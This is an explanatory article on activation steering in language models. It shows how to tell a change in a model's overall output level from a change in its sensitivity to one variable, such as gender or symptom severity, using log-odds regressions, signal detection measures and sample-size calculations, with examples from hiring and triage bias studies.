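# Steering a model's sensitivity to a variable rather than its output level

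## Output level, sensitivity, and how activations are steered

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt, without retraining it. Researchers have mostly used it to make a type of response more or less common, for example to get shorter answers or more refusals. The same tools can also change how much a response depends on one fact in the prompt, such as a job applicant's gender or the severity of a patient's symptoms. The two effects require different interventions, and a researcher who measures only one of them can easily mistake it for the other.

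Suppose a company screens job applications with a language model, and the model recommends an interview for 40% of men and 50% of women whose résumés are otherwise identical. One edit to the model raises both rates by ten points, to 50% and 60%, so women keep their advantage. This edit changes the output level, which is how often or how strongly the model gives a response on average over all values of a variable, here gender. A different edit to the original model brings both rates to 45%. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the model recommends as many interviews as before, but gender no longer makes a difference. This edit changes the sensitivity, which is how much the response changes when the variable changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

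A simple equation separates the two:

log odds of an interview = a + b·x + (other factors)

The variable x is coded as −½ for men and +½ for women, and the other factors are everything else in the résumé and the prompt. Level interventions change a, and sensitivity interventions change b. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit.

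| | Men | Women | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 40% | 50% | −0.20 | 0.41 |
| Both rates up ten points | 50% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Both rates at 45% | 45% | 45% | −0.20 | 0 |

Raising both rates leaves b unchanged, because women's odds of an interview are 1.5 times men's before and after. Equalising the rates takes b to zero and barely changes a. The change in a is small only because x is centred. If men were coded as 0 and women as 1, a would be the log odds for men alone, and the equalising edit would look like a rise in level. The scale also matters, because the same shift in log odds changes a rate of 50% much more than a rate of 95%.

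To estimate b, an experimenter writes counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in the value of one variable, so the other factors drop out of the difference between the outputs. That difference varies from pair to pair, so b is an average and can hide effects that cancel out. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, swapped the patient's gender, along with a matching first name, in 9,346 emergency department cases. The swap changed the urgency rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. In Nemotron-3-Super, the model with the highest rate, the changes went against women and against men almost equally often, so its average b for gender must be close to zero despite the frequent changes. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the changes went against women about twice as often as against men.

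### Which sensitivity to aim for

In hiring, b should be near zero for gender because an employer has no legitimate reason to use gender when choosing between identical résumés, but it often is not. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found race and gender gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

In medical triage, the severity of the symptoms should have a large b. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions, and asked for one of four recommendations, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Where only one answer was correct, the tool got 93.0% of semi-urgent and 76.9% of urgent cases right. But in 51.6% of the emergencies it recommended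 seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and in 64.8% of the nonurgent cases it recommended too much care. A low b for severity would produce this clustering around the middle recommendations. Raising b would reduce both kinds of error, whereas raising a, so that everyone gets more urgent advice, would catch more emergencies but also send more people with a sore throat to the doctor.

However, the evidence on emergencies comes from only two clinical scenarios, one of which (asthma) produced 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test, the tool missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke. The multiple-choice format may also have affected the results. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran a reconstructed set of these cases through small open models in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*. Free-text answers raised accuracy by 16.7 points in one model and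 lowered it by 10 in another.

The same health tool, however, responded too readily to remarks that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, such a remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model is too sensitive without specifying the variable.

Lower sensitivity is not always better. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase at a time to children's emergency cases, such as a line on insurance status, and recorded how often the urgency rating changed. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on triage cases cut that rate from 16.02% to 5.27%, but a model that gave every child the middle rating would score 0%. Aljohani and colleagues therefore call all such changes "counterfactual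 sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for those without a clinical justification. Race, language or income should not change the rating unless they bear on the clinical picture, but some other kinds of context can sometimes justify a change.

Social scientists who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents have a third aim, which is to make b equal its value in people. In current models, b is too high in some cases and too low in others. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in simulated respondents. Part of that excess could arise because simulated respondents vary too little in other ways, since the share explained depends on the remaining variation as well as on b. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*,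 found too small an effect when they reconstructed two experiments that tell participants how common a view on climate change is. The information moved people's beliefs about the norm by 0.351 standard deviations, but moved those of Claude Sonnet 5.5's simulated participants by only 0.065.

A model can be too sensitive to one variable and not sensitive enough to another, and no single adjustment of its overall responsiveness could correct both errors. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* compares 12 models with human raters of situations in which one person helps another. Ten of the models reacted more strongly than people to whether the need was urgent, and eleven reacted less strongly to whether they were answering as the giver or the receiver.

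A simulation can also get the level roughly right and the sensitivity wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The models' errors were 1.07 times those of simple regressions when predicting individual responses, and 2.10 times when predicting the effects of the experiment's interventions. Choosing the prompt that predicted responses best made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Tuning a simulation on responses alone therefore mostly tunes a, and may make b less accurate.

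The right value of b is sometimes disputed. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas in a plain version and in versions that stressed the benefits of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering, or replaced strangers with family. Most additions made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely, and the size of the shift did not depend on how strictly a model kept to the rules in the plain version. Models that agreed more with people on the plain version did not agree more with them on the shifts, although the human survey was small, with 132 participants and 20 dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system may need low sensitivity to such context to stay strictly rule-based, while the owner of a personal assistant may want it to consider relationships or feelings.

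### From activations to an answer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each one. *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.1 8B, in which the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called activations. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, whatever an experimenter adds at one layer tends to persist into later ones.

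At the end, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token by means of a linear readout, that is, a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the answer is yes or no and other tokens have negligible probability, the log odds of yes are simply the difference between two scores:

log odds = (w_yes − w_no) · h

where h is the final vector, after a normalisation step, and w_yes and w_no are the weights for the two tokens. This is one reason to work in log odds. Moving h a fixed distance along w_yes − w_no changes them by a fixed amount, wherever h started. If switching the applicant from male to female moves h by a vector v, then b is the product (w_yes − w_no) · v. For an edit at an earlier layer the equation holds only approximately, since the layers in between can bend, amplify or cancel the change.

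A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream that an experimenter adds during inference to change behaviour. The usual way to find one is to take the difference of two means. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of prompts, A and B, and subtracts the average activation on A from the average on B. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes the intervention itself as

h ← h + αv

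with α for the strength. What v stands for depends entirely on the contrast between the sets. Ma subtracts the average activation for 20-year-old characters from that for 40-year-olds, and assigns gender and the other variables at random so that they average out. That gives a direction for the variable, age. Ma also contrasts trials by the model's decision, which gives a direction for the response. The two are easy to confuse when a paper speaks only of "the steering vector", and they do different work: adding a response direction pushes towards an answer, while the variable's direction is where an experimenter would look for the input to b.

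How well steering works also depends on which token the activations come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested steering on three models. Their average success rate was 0.476 with vectors from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and about 0.2 with vectors from answers that already displayed the target behaviour.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports a typical result from steering which of two documents a Qwen model's answer follows. The unsteered model followed the second document 51.5% of the time. Adding a vector for this choice raised the rate to 74.7%, subtracting it lowered the rate to 32.2%, and a random vector had almost no effect. These are changes in output level, and an overall rate cannot show whether the choice also came to depend more or less on anything in the documents.

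A probe is a simple classifier that reads a variable from a model's activations, often by a weighted sum much like the model's own readout. Unlike that readout, a probe is trained by the experimenter on labelled activations, and it may find information that the model doesn't use. Inference-Time Intervention, one of the methods that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises, trains a probe on each of the model's attention heads to tell true from false answers. It then steers only the heads whose probes are most accurate.

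A probe can find information in the activations that the model's answer doesn't depend on. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly using the activations over the case description. The same information was harder to recover at the token where the model was about to choose a letter, and the medical features they had identified contributed nothing directly to the choice. They had identified only a few such features per layer, so others may have carried the information. Still, the finding is consistent with a model that represents severity well but gives it too little weight in the answer. Steering might be able to correct a low b of that kind.

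### The families of intervention

Constant steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every input, and mainly changes a. Rescaling multiplies the part of an activation that lies along the variable's direction, measured from a chosen midpoint, so that b shrinks or grows. Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks applied to race and gender, sets that part to a fixed neutral value, which is equivalent to rescaling by zero. Steering with an interaction term uses a statistical model of the response that includes the product of steering strength and x. The coefficient on that product measures how much a given vector changes b. A gate is a function of the activations that determines whether, or how strongly, to steer a particular input. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), gated steering kept a model's internal states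 closer to those produced by an ordinary prompt than constant steering did. Adding a constant vector can also change b if the vector's direction sets the weight of other information, such as how much an answer relies on a document in the prompt.

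## Measuring a change in sensitivity separately from a change in level

To learn whether steering has changed a, b or both, an experimenter has to vary the steering strength and the variable x together. The procedure starts with a set of scenarios, such as résumés, and turns each one into a counterfactual pair. The experimenter runs every prompt at several values of the strength α, including zero, and fits one equation to all the answers:

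log odds = β0 + β1x + β2α + β3αx

With x coded as −½ and +½, β0 and β1 are the a and b of the unsteered model. Each unit of α adds β2 to the level and β3 to the sensitivity, so the sensitivity at strength α is β1 + β3α. Steering changes sensitivity only if β3, the coefficient of the interaction term αx, is not zero. In the interview example, α is 0 for the original model and 1 for the edited one. The edit that raised both rates by ten points has β2 = 0.41 and β3 = 0. The edit that equalised the rates has β2 close to 0 and β3 = −0.41.

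The equation assumes that the level and the sensitivity both change linearly with α. This assumption can fail, for instance when a very strong vector garbles the answers, and an experimenter who tests only one strength cannot detect the failure. It is safer to first plot the gap in output between the two values of x at each strength, then fit the line only where the plot is roughly straight. Negative strengths are useful too, because a vector that controls sensitivity should raise it in one direction and lower it in the other.

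If the answer is a single token, the experimenter can calculate its log odds from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling answers and counting them. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this with six open-weight models, each before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, asked every question with the two options in both orders, and averaged the results. On short chat messages, one base model answered "AI" 89% of the time with one order and never with the other. Laubrock also excluded conditions from the statistical comparisons if the two answers together had less than 30% of the probability. The log odds then describe a choice that the model would rarely make. If a model reasons in writing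 before it answers, the final probabilities depend on that reasoning, so the experimenter has to sample complete responses.

A β3 that differs from zero still needs to be compared with controls, because steering far enough in almost any direction can disturb the answers. In his steering tests, Laubrock ranked each direction's effect among the effects of 100 control directions. Fifty of these were random, and each of the other 50 was the difference in mean activations between two random halves of the texts.

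### The scale problem

A gap of 1 in log odds is 23 percentage points if the lower of the two rates is 50%, and 3 points if it is 95%. Suppose a vector adds 2.94 to everyone's log odds and does nothing else:

| | Lower group | Higher group | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.00 |
| Steered | 95% | 98% | 3 | 1.00 |

Someone who looks only at percentages would conclude that steering had removed most of the model's sensitivity, although β3 is exactly zero. They would also miss an increase in sensitivity if steering moved two groups from 50% and 60% to 85% and 95%. The gap stays at ten percentage points, but in log odds it triples from 0.41 to 1.21.

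Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Statisticians have long known that many interactions depend on the scale of measurement. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. On a 100 km trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal increases in speed produce unequal changes in travel time.

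The psychologist Loftus (1978) made the general argument in *On interpretation of interactions* with an invented memory experiment. The probability of recall falls faster over time in one condition than in another. The experimenter wants to know whether the quality of the stored information also falls faster, which depends on the curve linking quality to recall. Loftus drew four plausible curves. The difference in forgetting remained with two of them, vanished with the third and reversed with the fourth.

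Only a crossover interaction survives every change of scale that preserves the order of the values. Steering can produce one by reversing the gap, so that the group that was behind is now ahead, or by moving the two groups in opposite directions, as when a model sends severe cases to hospital more often and mild cases less often. Loftus also includes interactions in which the lines touch without crossing, so an edit that closes a gap completely has reduced sensitivity on any such scale.

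A partial reduction is harder to interpret because the result depends on the scale. If steering lowers two groups' interview rates from 40% and 60% to 10% and 15%, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, and from 0.81 to 0.46 in log odds. But the favoured group is still 1.5 times as likely to get an interview, so sensitivity is unchanged on a scale of relative rates.

Researchers studying language models have a reason to prefer log odds that Loftus's memory researchers did not have. Loftus exempted cases in which the exact function from the hidden quantity to the probability is known. It is known for a one-word answer, because the log odds are the difference between two token scores. The exemption covers only the step from scores to probability, not the layers between an edit and the scores.

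Economists have approached the same problem from the side of the probabilities. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that the interaction in probability can even have the opposite sign to the coefficient. For two variables that are each either 0 or 1, Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give it as a double difference. Applied to steering, this is

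(P₁₁ − P₀₁) − (P₁₀ − P₀₀)

where P is the rate of yes, the first subscript is the group and the second says whether steering is on. In the table above the double difference is 3 − 23 = −20 points with β3 = 0. If steering had also raised sensitivity, with β3 = 0.5, the higher group would reach 98.8% and the double difference would still be −19 points. Misreadings are common. A review that Norton and colleagues cite found 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in such models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

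Whether to use the coefficient or the change in percentage points depends on the claim. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) separates mechanical interactions, which arise because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, from conceptual ones, in which one variable alters the influence of the other. The coefficient captures only the conceptual part, so a researcher who wants to know whether a vector changed the weight that a model gives to gender should look at β3. An employer who wants to know how many more women than men will get interviews needs percentage points, because the flattening affects how many applicants are interviewed. Simonsohn also reports the econometrician William Greene's objection to averaging the probability effect over all cases, which is that a large positive effect in one range can cancel a large negative one in another.

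An experimenter should therefore report the rate for each value of x at each strength, the gap in both log odds and percentage points, and β3 with its confidence interval. Readers can then recompute the result on the scale they prefer. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper on why people find repeated statements more believable, similarly plots one interaction on several scales.

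One weakness of log odds is that their overall spread differs between models. In Laubrock's experiments, the log odds for texts of the same class had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 after post-training. An intervention that doubled all the log odds would double b for every variable, including gender and severity. To detect this, an experimenter can measure b for a second variable that the intervention should not affect. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also rescales the log odds, so it must stay constant.

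### How many answers the test needs

Changes in sensitivity are harder to detect than changes in level. Take the simplest design, with two values of x and steering either on or off, which gives four cells. If an experimenter samples n independent answers in a cell and a proportion p of them are yes, the estimated log odds have a variance of about 1/(np(1−p)), or 4/n when p is near 50%. The change in the gap combines four such estimates, so its variance is 16/n and its standard error is 4/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, that change must be about 2.8 standard errors. A change of 0.3 in the log-odds gap, which near 50% is seven or eight percentage points, therefore needs

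n = (2.8 × 4 / 0.3)² ≈ 1,400

answers in each cell, or 5,600 in total. Near 90% the figure rises to about 3,900 per cell, and near 95% to about 7,300. A change of 0.3 in the level needs only about 350 per cell near 50%, because all four cells contribute to an average instead of a difference between differences.

So a study can easily be large enough to detect a level effect but far too small to measure a change in sensitivity. With 300 answers per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the gap extends 0.45 either way. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the data would be compatible with steering having removed the entire gender gap of 0.41 in the interview example. Anyone who claims that steering did not change sensitivity should report the largest change the interval allows.

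Pairing lowers these numbers because each scenario appears in all four cells, so much of its individual effect cancels out. If the answers have the same correlation r between any two cells, the required number of scenarios falls to 1,400 × (1 − r). With r = 0.8, about 280 scenarios are enough, assuming the pooled change is still 0.3. When answer rates are near 50%, this correlation means that two cells agree on nine scenarios out of ten.

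Reading the log odds directly helps even more, because each scenario then gives its own change in the gap, free of sampling noise. The number of scenarios required is (2.8 × s / 0.3)², where s is the standard deviation of that change across scenarios. This is about 87 scenarios if s is 1 and 22 if it is 0.5. A pilot run can provide an estimate of s.

Pairing also makes it possible to avoid a less obvious error, in which pooling scenarios makes a change in level look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose one résumé is weak, with log odds of −3, another is strong, with log odds of +3, and gender shifts both by 1. Pooled over the two résumés, the rates for men and women are 47.7% and 52.3%, a gap of only 0.19 in log odds, because the shift barely changes rates that are already near 0% or 100%. If steering then moved both résumés towards the middle, the pooled gap would grow although neither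 had become more sensitive to gender. Computing the gap within each scenario and then averaging avoids this error, as does giving every scenario its own intercept in the regression.

Many answers to one scenario reveal little about how the model treats other cases, so they can't replace answers to many scenarios. To account for this when comparing two versions of a model, Laubrock used a paired bootstrap, which recomputes the difference on many random resamples of the data, and resampled whole groups of related texts instead of single texts. For counterfactual pairs, the equivalent is to resample whole scenarios, keeping all the versions and strengths of each one together.

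### d′ and criterion

Psychologists separate the same two quantities with signal detection theory, which treats every decision as a comparison between some amount of evidence and a threshold. A hit is a yes when yes is correct, and a false alarm is a yes when it is not. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms, and z converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), then

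d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

d′ measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case. The criterion c measures how much evidence the model needs before answering yes, and is positive when the model leans towards no. Suppose a triage model sends 80% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones to the emergency department. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.3) is −0.52, d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. The table adds two ways steering might change this model.

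| | Severe cases sent | Mild cases sent | c | d′ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 80% | 30% | −0.16 | 1.37 | 0.27 | 2.23 |
| Readier to say yes | 91% | 49% | −0.66 | 1.37 | 1.14 | 2.35 |
| Better at telling cases apart | 90% | 20% | −0.22 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 3.58 |

If x is −½ for mild cases and +½ for severe ones, d′ and b are both the difference between the two rates after a transformation, and c and a are both the average of the transformed rates, with the sign reversed for c. The transformation uses the normal curve for d′ and c, and the logistic curve for b and a. When both rates are near 50%, b is about 1.6 times d′. The formulas also work for a variable such as gender, where neither value makes "yes" the correct answer, but "hit" and "false alarm" then lose their meaning. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use both measures in a study of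 when models choose to act.

d′, which Loftus mentions as one way around the scale problem, is itself a choice of scale, and it diverges from log odds near 0% and 100%. A gap of 1 in log odds corresponds to a d′ of 0.62 between 50% and 73%, but 0.43 between 95% and 98%. The pure level shift from the scale example would therefore look like a loss of almost a third of d′. If a claim about sensitivity holds on only one of these scales, the rates are probably too extreme to settle it.

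d′ can also be computed without a threshold. Laubrock took every pair of one AI text and one human text and found the share in which the AI text had the higher log odds of the answer "AI". This share is called the AUC, and d′ is √2 · z(AUC), so an AUC of 76% gives a d′ of 1. This d′ depends only on the order of the texts' log odds, so it stays the same if an intervention doubles them all, whereas b doubles.

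This d′ is roughly b divided by the spread of log odds among cases of the same kind. If b = 1, d′ is 2 when the spread is 0.5 and 0.5 when the spread is 2. Because d′ depends on how varied the test scenarios are, values from two studies are comparable only if both use the same scenarios. d′ is better for measuring whether a model can sort cases, and b for measuring how far its answer moves when one fact changes.

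Signal detection theory assumes that anything that only makes one answer more attractive moves the criterion, c, and leaves sensitivity, d′, fixed. Laubrock's November 2026 paper tested this in language models by telling them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% increased the tendency to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share, so the criterion could not move. The average shift in c across all 72 was 1.19.

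Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, with no consistent direction. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about four. So the assumption that d′ stays constant is a fair approximation for these models, but not strictly true. In the 14 comparisons where the model's answers varied enough for both measures to move freely, the response criterion (c) shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed d′ by a similar amount, 0.16.

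A change in d′ of 0.1 or 0.2 after steering is therefore weak evidence of a change in sensitivity, even if it is statistically significant, because rewording a prompt can change d′ by as much. This may be partly because the shift in log odds was uneven, which can change how the texts rank. The stated share moved the base models' log odds by nearly the same amount for every text, but in post-trained models the size of the shift varied widely between texts.

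Laubrock's main result shows why it is useful to measure sensitivity separately from level. Probes on the models' activations could distinguish AI from human texts, with a median d′ of 1.35 even for chat messages cut to 25 words, but the d′ of the models' own answers was often near zero or negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper articles, so human texts tended to get the higher log odds of "AI". A change in level can't fix that, because it shifts the log odds of all the texts together. On average, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. But it raised the low d′ of several base models on a different task, which was to judge whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true.

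Laubrock also looked for where two models had lost their sensitivity to authorship, by swapping activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of each model at layer 16 of 32. Swapping them at the tokens of the text changed nothing, but swapping them at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the difference in sensitivity. With the base model's activations at the question and answer cue, the d′ of the fine-tuned Apertus model rose from −0.04 to 0.41, almost the base model's 0.43. In Apertus, the text tokens did contribute in the lower layers. The result suggests that, from the middle layers on, steering the tokens after the case description is a more promising way to raise a low b than steering the description itself.

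### White-box sensitivity auditing

Counterfactual pairs work well when a variable is easy to rewrite. Gender and race are harder to rewrite because names, dialect or hobbies can also indicate them, and nobody can list every such clue. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) therefore varies the concept inside the model instead of in the prompt. The method is "white-box" because it needs access to the model's activations, and it has four steps.

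1. Find a steering vector v for the concept, such as male to female, from texts that need not come from the same domain as the task.
2. Take prompts for the task and delete or neutralise any explicit mention of the concept.
3. At the chosen layer, remove whatever the activation h already contains along the vector's direction, then add the vector back at strength λ.
4. Repeat for λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and fit a straight line to the output. Its slope is the sensitivity score.

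The edit in the third step is

h′ = h − ρu + λv, with ρ = (h − h₀) · u

where u is v scaled to length 1 and h₀ is the average activation on neutral texts. The subtraction gives every prompt the same starting point, so λ sets the value of the concept instead of adding to an unknown amount. In the regression at the start of this section, λ takes the place of x, not of α. Cyberey and colleagues scale v so that the range from −1 to 1 matches how strongly the model itself associates texts with either end of the concept.

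They tried the method on four simulated tasks, mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- **Judicial:** decide on a conviction, or between life imprisonment and death, when the only evidence is something the defendant said, in African American or White mainstream English.
- **Credit scoring:** rate 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- **Admissions:** accept or reject university applicants from their grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name.
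- **Medical:** answer exam questions about patients of different gender or ethnicity.

The prompt-based comparison and the steering audit both found little bias in most models on admissions and medicine, so the audit does not find bias everywhere. Their results differed most on convictions. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, changing the dialect altered the conviction rate by about 2.5 percentage points (2.91 in the detailed results), while the steering slope was about 20 points towards convicting Black defendants. In credit scoring, Llama 3.1 8B rated men as bad risks 0.69 points more often than women when the prompt stated the gender, while the steering slope was 5.11 points in the same direction.

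To check the larger estimates from steering, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender in the credit prompts with first names, sorted by the share of girls among the babies given each name. The names' positions along the gender vector correlated with that share at 0.70 to 0.82, depending on the model. With only the most masculine and most feminine names, the gap in Llama rose to 4.26 points, close to the steering slope. For a finance model based on Llama 3, stating the gender had suggested a bias of 1.10 points against women, but names and steering both indicated a bias against men. This is good evidence that stating a gender can understate a model's sensitivity to it. The match in size between the name gap and the steering slope is less secure because it depends on using only the most extreme names. Including slightly less one-sided names reduced Llama's gap to 1.26 points.

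Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering changed how much the output depended on the other facts in a credit application, such as credit history. For each fact, they calculated the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the output that the fact explains by itself. Steering changed the indices of the five most important facts by at most 0.01, while stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07. Steering had a slightly larger side effect in the admissions task, where it lowered the index of the applicant's grades in one model from 0.63 to 0.58.

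Cyberey and colleagues also repeated the audit with vectors from a different set of texts. In the judicial task, the direction of the bias never changed, but the slope for Saul-7B fell from 19.66 to 4.62. The two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, which the researchers give as the likely reason for the drop. Even so, the study's most striking number depends heavily on the choice of vector.

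A more basic objection is that the slope along an injected direction may not match the model's sensitivity on real inputs. For a linear readout, the slope is (w_yes − w_no) · v, where v is the experimenter's vector. For a real prompt pair, b uses the difference between the two activations, which can be shorter than v and point in a somewhat different direction. Length alone could explain the disagreement over Saul-7B. If the two dialects were 0.15 apart on the λ scale, a slope of 19.66 would predict a gap of 2.9 points, which matches the gap the prompts produced. An auditor can measure this distance by projecting the activations of real pairs onto v.

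When the prompt named the defendant's race, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 14.70 points, and the other three models also favoured Black defendants. Length cannot explain this result. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often do not associate a sentence in dialect with the group named in its label. An explicit mention of race may also trigger caution that the models learned in training, or a vector built from dialect may carry informality as well as race. In any of these cases, a model's sensitivity to race depends on how race enters the prompt, so an auditor needs to test the ways that will occur in use.

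The slopes are also in percentage points, so they have the same scale problem. A model that convicts nearly everyone will have a shallow slope no matter how much weight it gives to race. Fitting the line to log odds would avoid this.

The audit's slope can be misleading when used to judge an intervention. If an edit removes gender from the activations at one layer and the auditor injects it again just after that point, the slope will be as steep as before, because the later layers still respond to gender in the same way. If the auditor injects it just before the edit, the slope along the gender direction will be zero. To find out whether the edited model's answers still depend on gender, the auditor has to run real counterfactual pairs through the whole model.

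## What adding the same vector to every input changes

Constant steering adds the same vector, αv, to every activation. If the steered activation goes straight to the readout, one line of algebra gives the effect. Writing w for w_yes − w_no, the log odds after steering are

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The first term, w · h, is the unsteered answer. The second, w · v, does not contain h, so it is the same for every prompt. In the regression with the interaction term, β2 equals w · v and β3 is zero, so adding v changes the output level but not the sensitivity.

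This holds even when v is the direction of the variable itself. Suppose g is the difference between the activations for a woman and a man with the same résumé, so that the gender gap b is w · g = 0.41. Adding g to every activation raises the log odds for both groups by 0.41, which produces the ten-point rise in both rates from the opening example. Subtracting g lowers the rates to 31% and 40%. Either way, the gap in log odds stays the same, because every applicant moves the same distance along the gender direction. To close the gap, the edit has to differ between applicants.

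*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the same result in terms of Bayes' rule, under which the log odds of a belief are the sum of a prior and the evidence. In this account, steering changes the prior, while examples in the prompt add evidence separately. When the researchers steered models towards a persona, the log odds of answers that matched the persona rose linearly with the strength of the vector.

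With more than two possible answers, the log odds between any two still shift at a constant rate as steering strength increases, but the probability of a single answer can rise and then fall. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved this for a simplified model with a linear readout and observed the same pattern in real language models. Most words related to the target concept became more likely up to a peak, then less likely as probability moved to the few words that the vector boosted most. A triage model steered towards urgency might recommend "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" more often at first, then less often as "go to the emergency department" replaces it. An experimenter who tracks only one recommendation could misread the result.

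### Where the equal shift breaks down

Experimenters usually steer a middle layer, and the layers after it can respond to the added vector. Suppose a unit in a later layer passes on positive values and outputs zero for negative ones. It receives −0.5 for men and +0.5 for women, so its outputs are 0 and 0.5. If steering adds 1 to both inputs, the outputs become 0.5 and 1.5, and the gender gap in this unit doubles. If steering subtracts 1, both outputs are zero and the gap disappears. A constant vector can therefore change b if the later layers respond more steeply to some input values than to others. Some directions change b systematically, by setting how much weight other information gets, but in general the experimenter has to measure β3 to find out whether a direction changes b.

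In the special case of saturation, the added vector moves every prompt onto the flat part of a function inside the model that levels off (an attention weight, for example, cannot exceed 1), which reduces the differences between prompts. Percentages also flatten near 0% and 100%, but this is only a measurement problem. In the persona experiments, models with long prompts were near the ceiling at every steering strength, so their sampled answers give little information about a or b.

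Normalisation affects every variable at once. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer and again before the readout. The following consequence is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to an activation of length 1 gives a sum of length √2, about 1.41. Restoring the original length divides everything by 1.41, so every component at right angles to the added vector shrinks to 0.71 of its size. With a linear readout, b shrinks by the same factor for any variable that those components carry. If the added vector is k times as long as the activation, the factor is 1/√(1 + k²).

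| Length of push ÷ length of activation | Remaining size of other components | A gap of 0.41 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

A small difference along v itself shrinks even more, to about 0.35 of its original size when the push is as long as the activation, because part of the difference only changes the activation's length, which normalisation cancels. So a strong push along the gender direction could reduce a model's sensitivity to gender, but it would also reduce its sensitivity to experience and qualifications. Measuring b for a few unrelated variables would reveal this side effect, but a d′ calculated from the order of the cases would not.

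The derivation assumes that the activations have the same length and that later layers do not compensate, so the real effect may be smaller or less even. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests strengths from 0 to 1 times the activation's own length, and the top of that range matches the push in the derivation.

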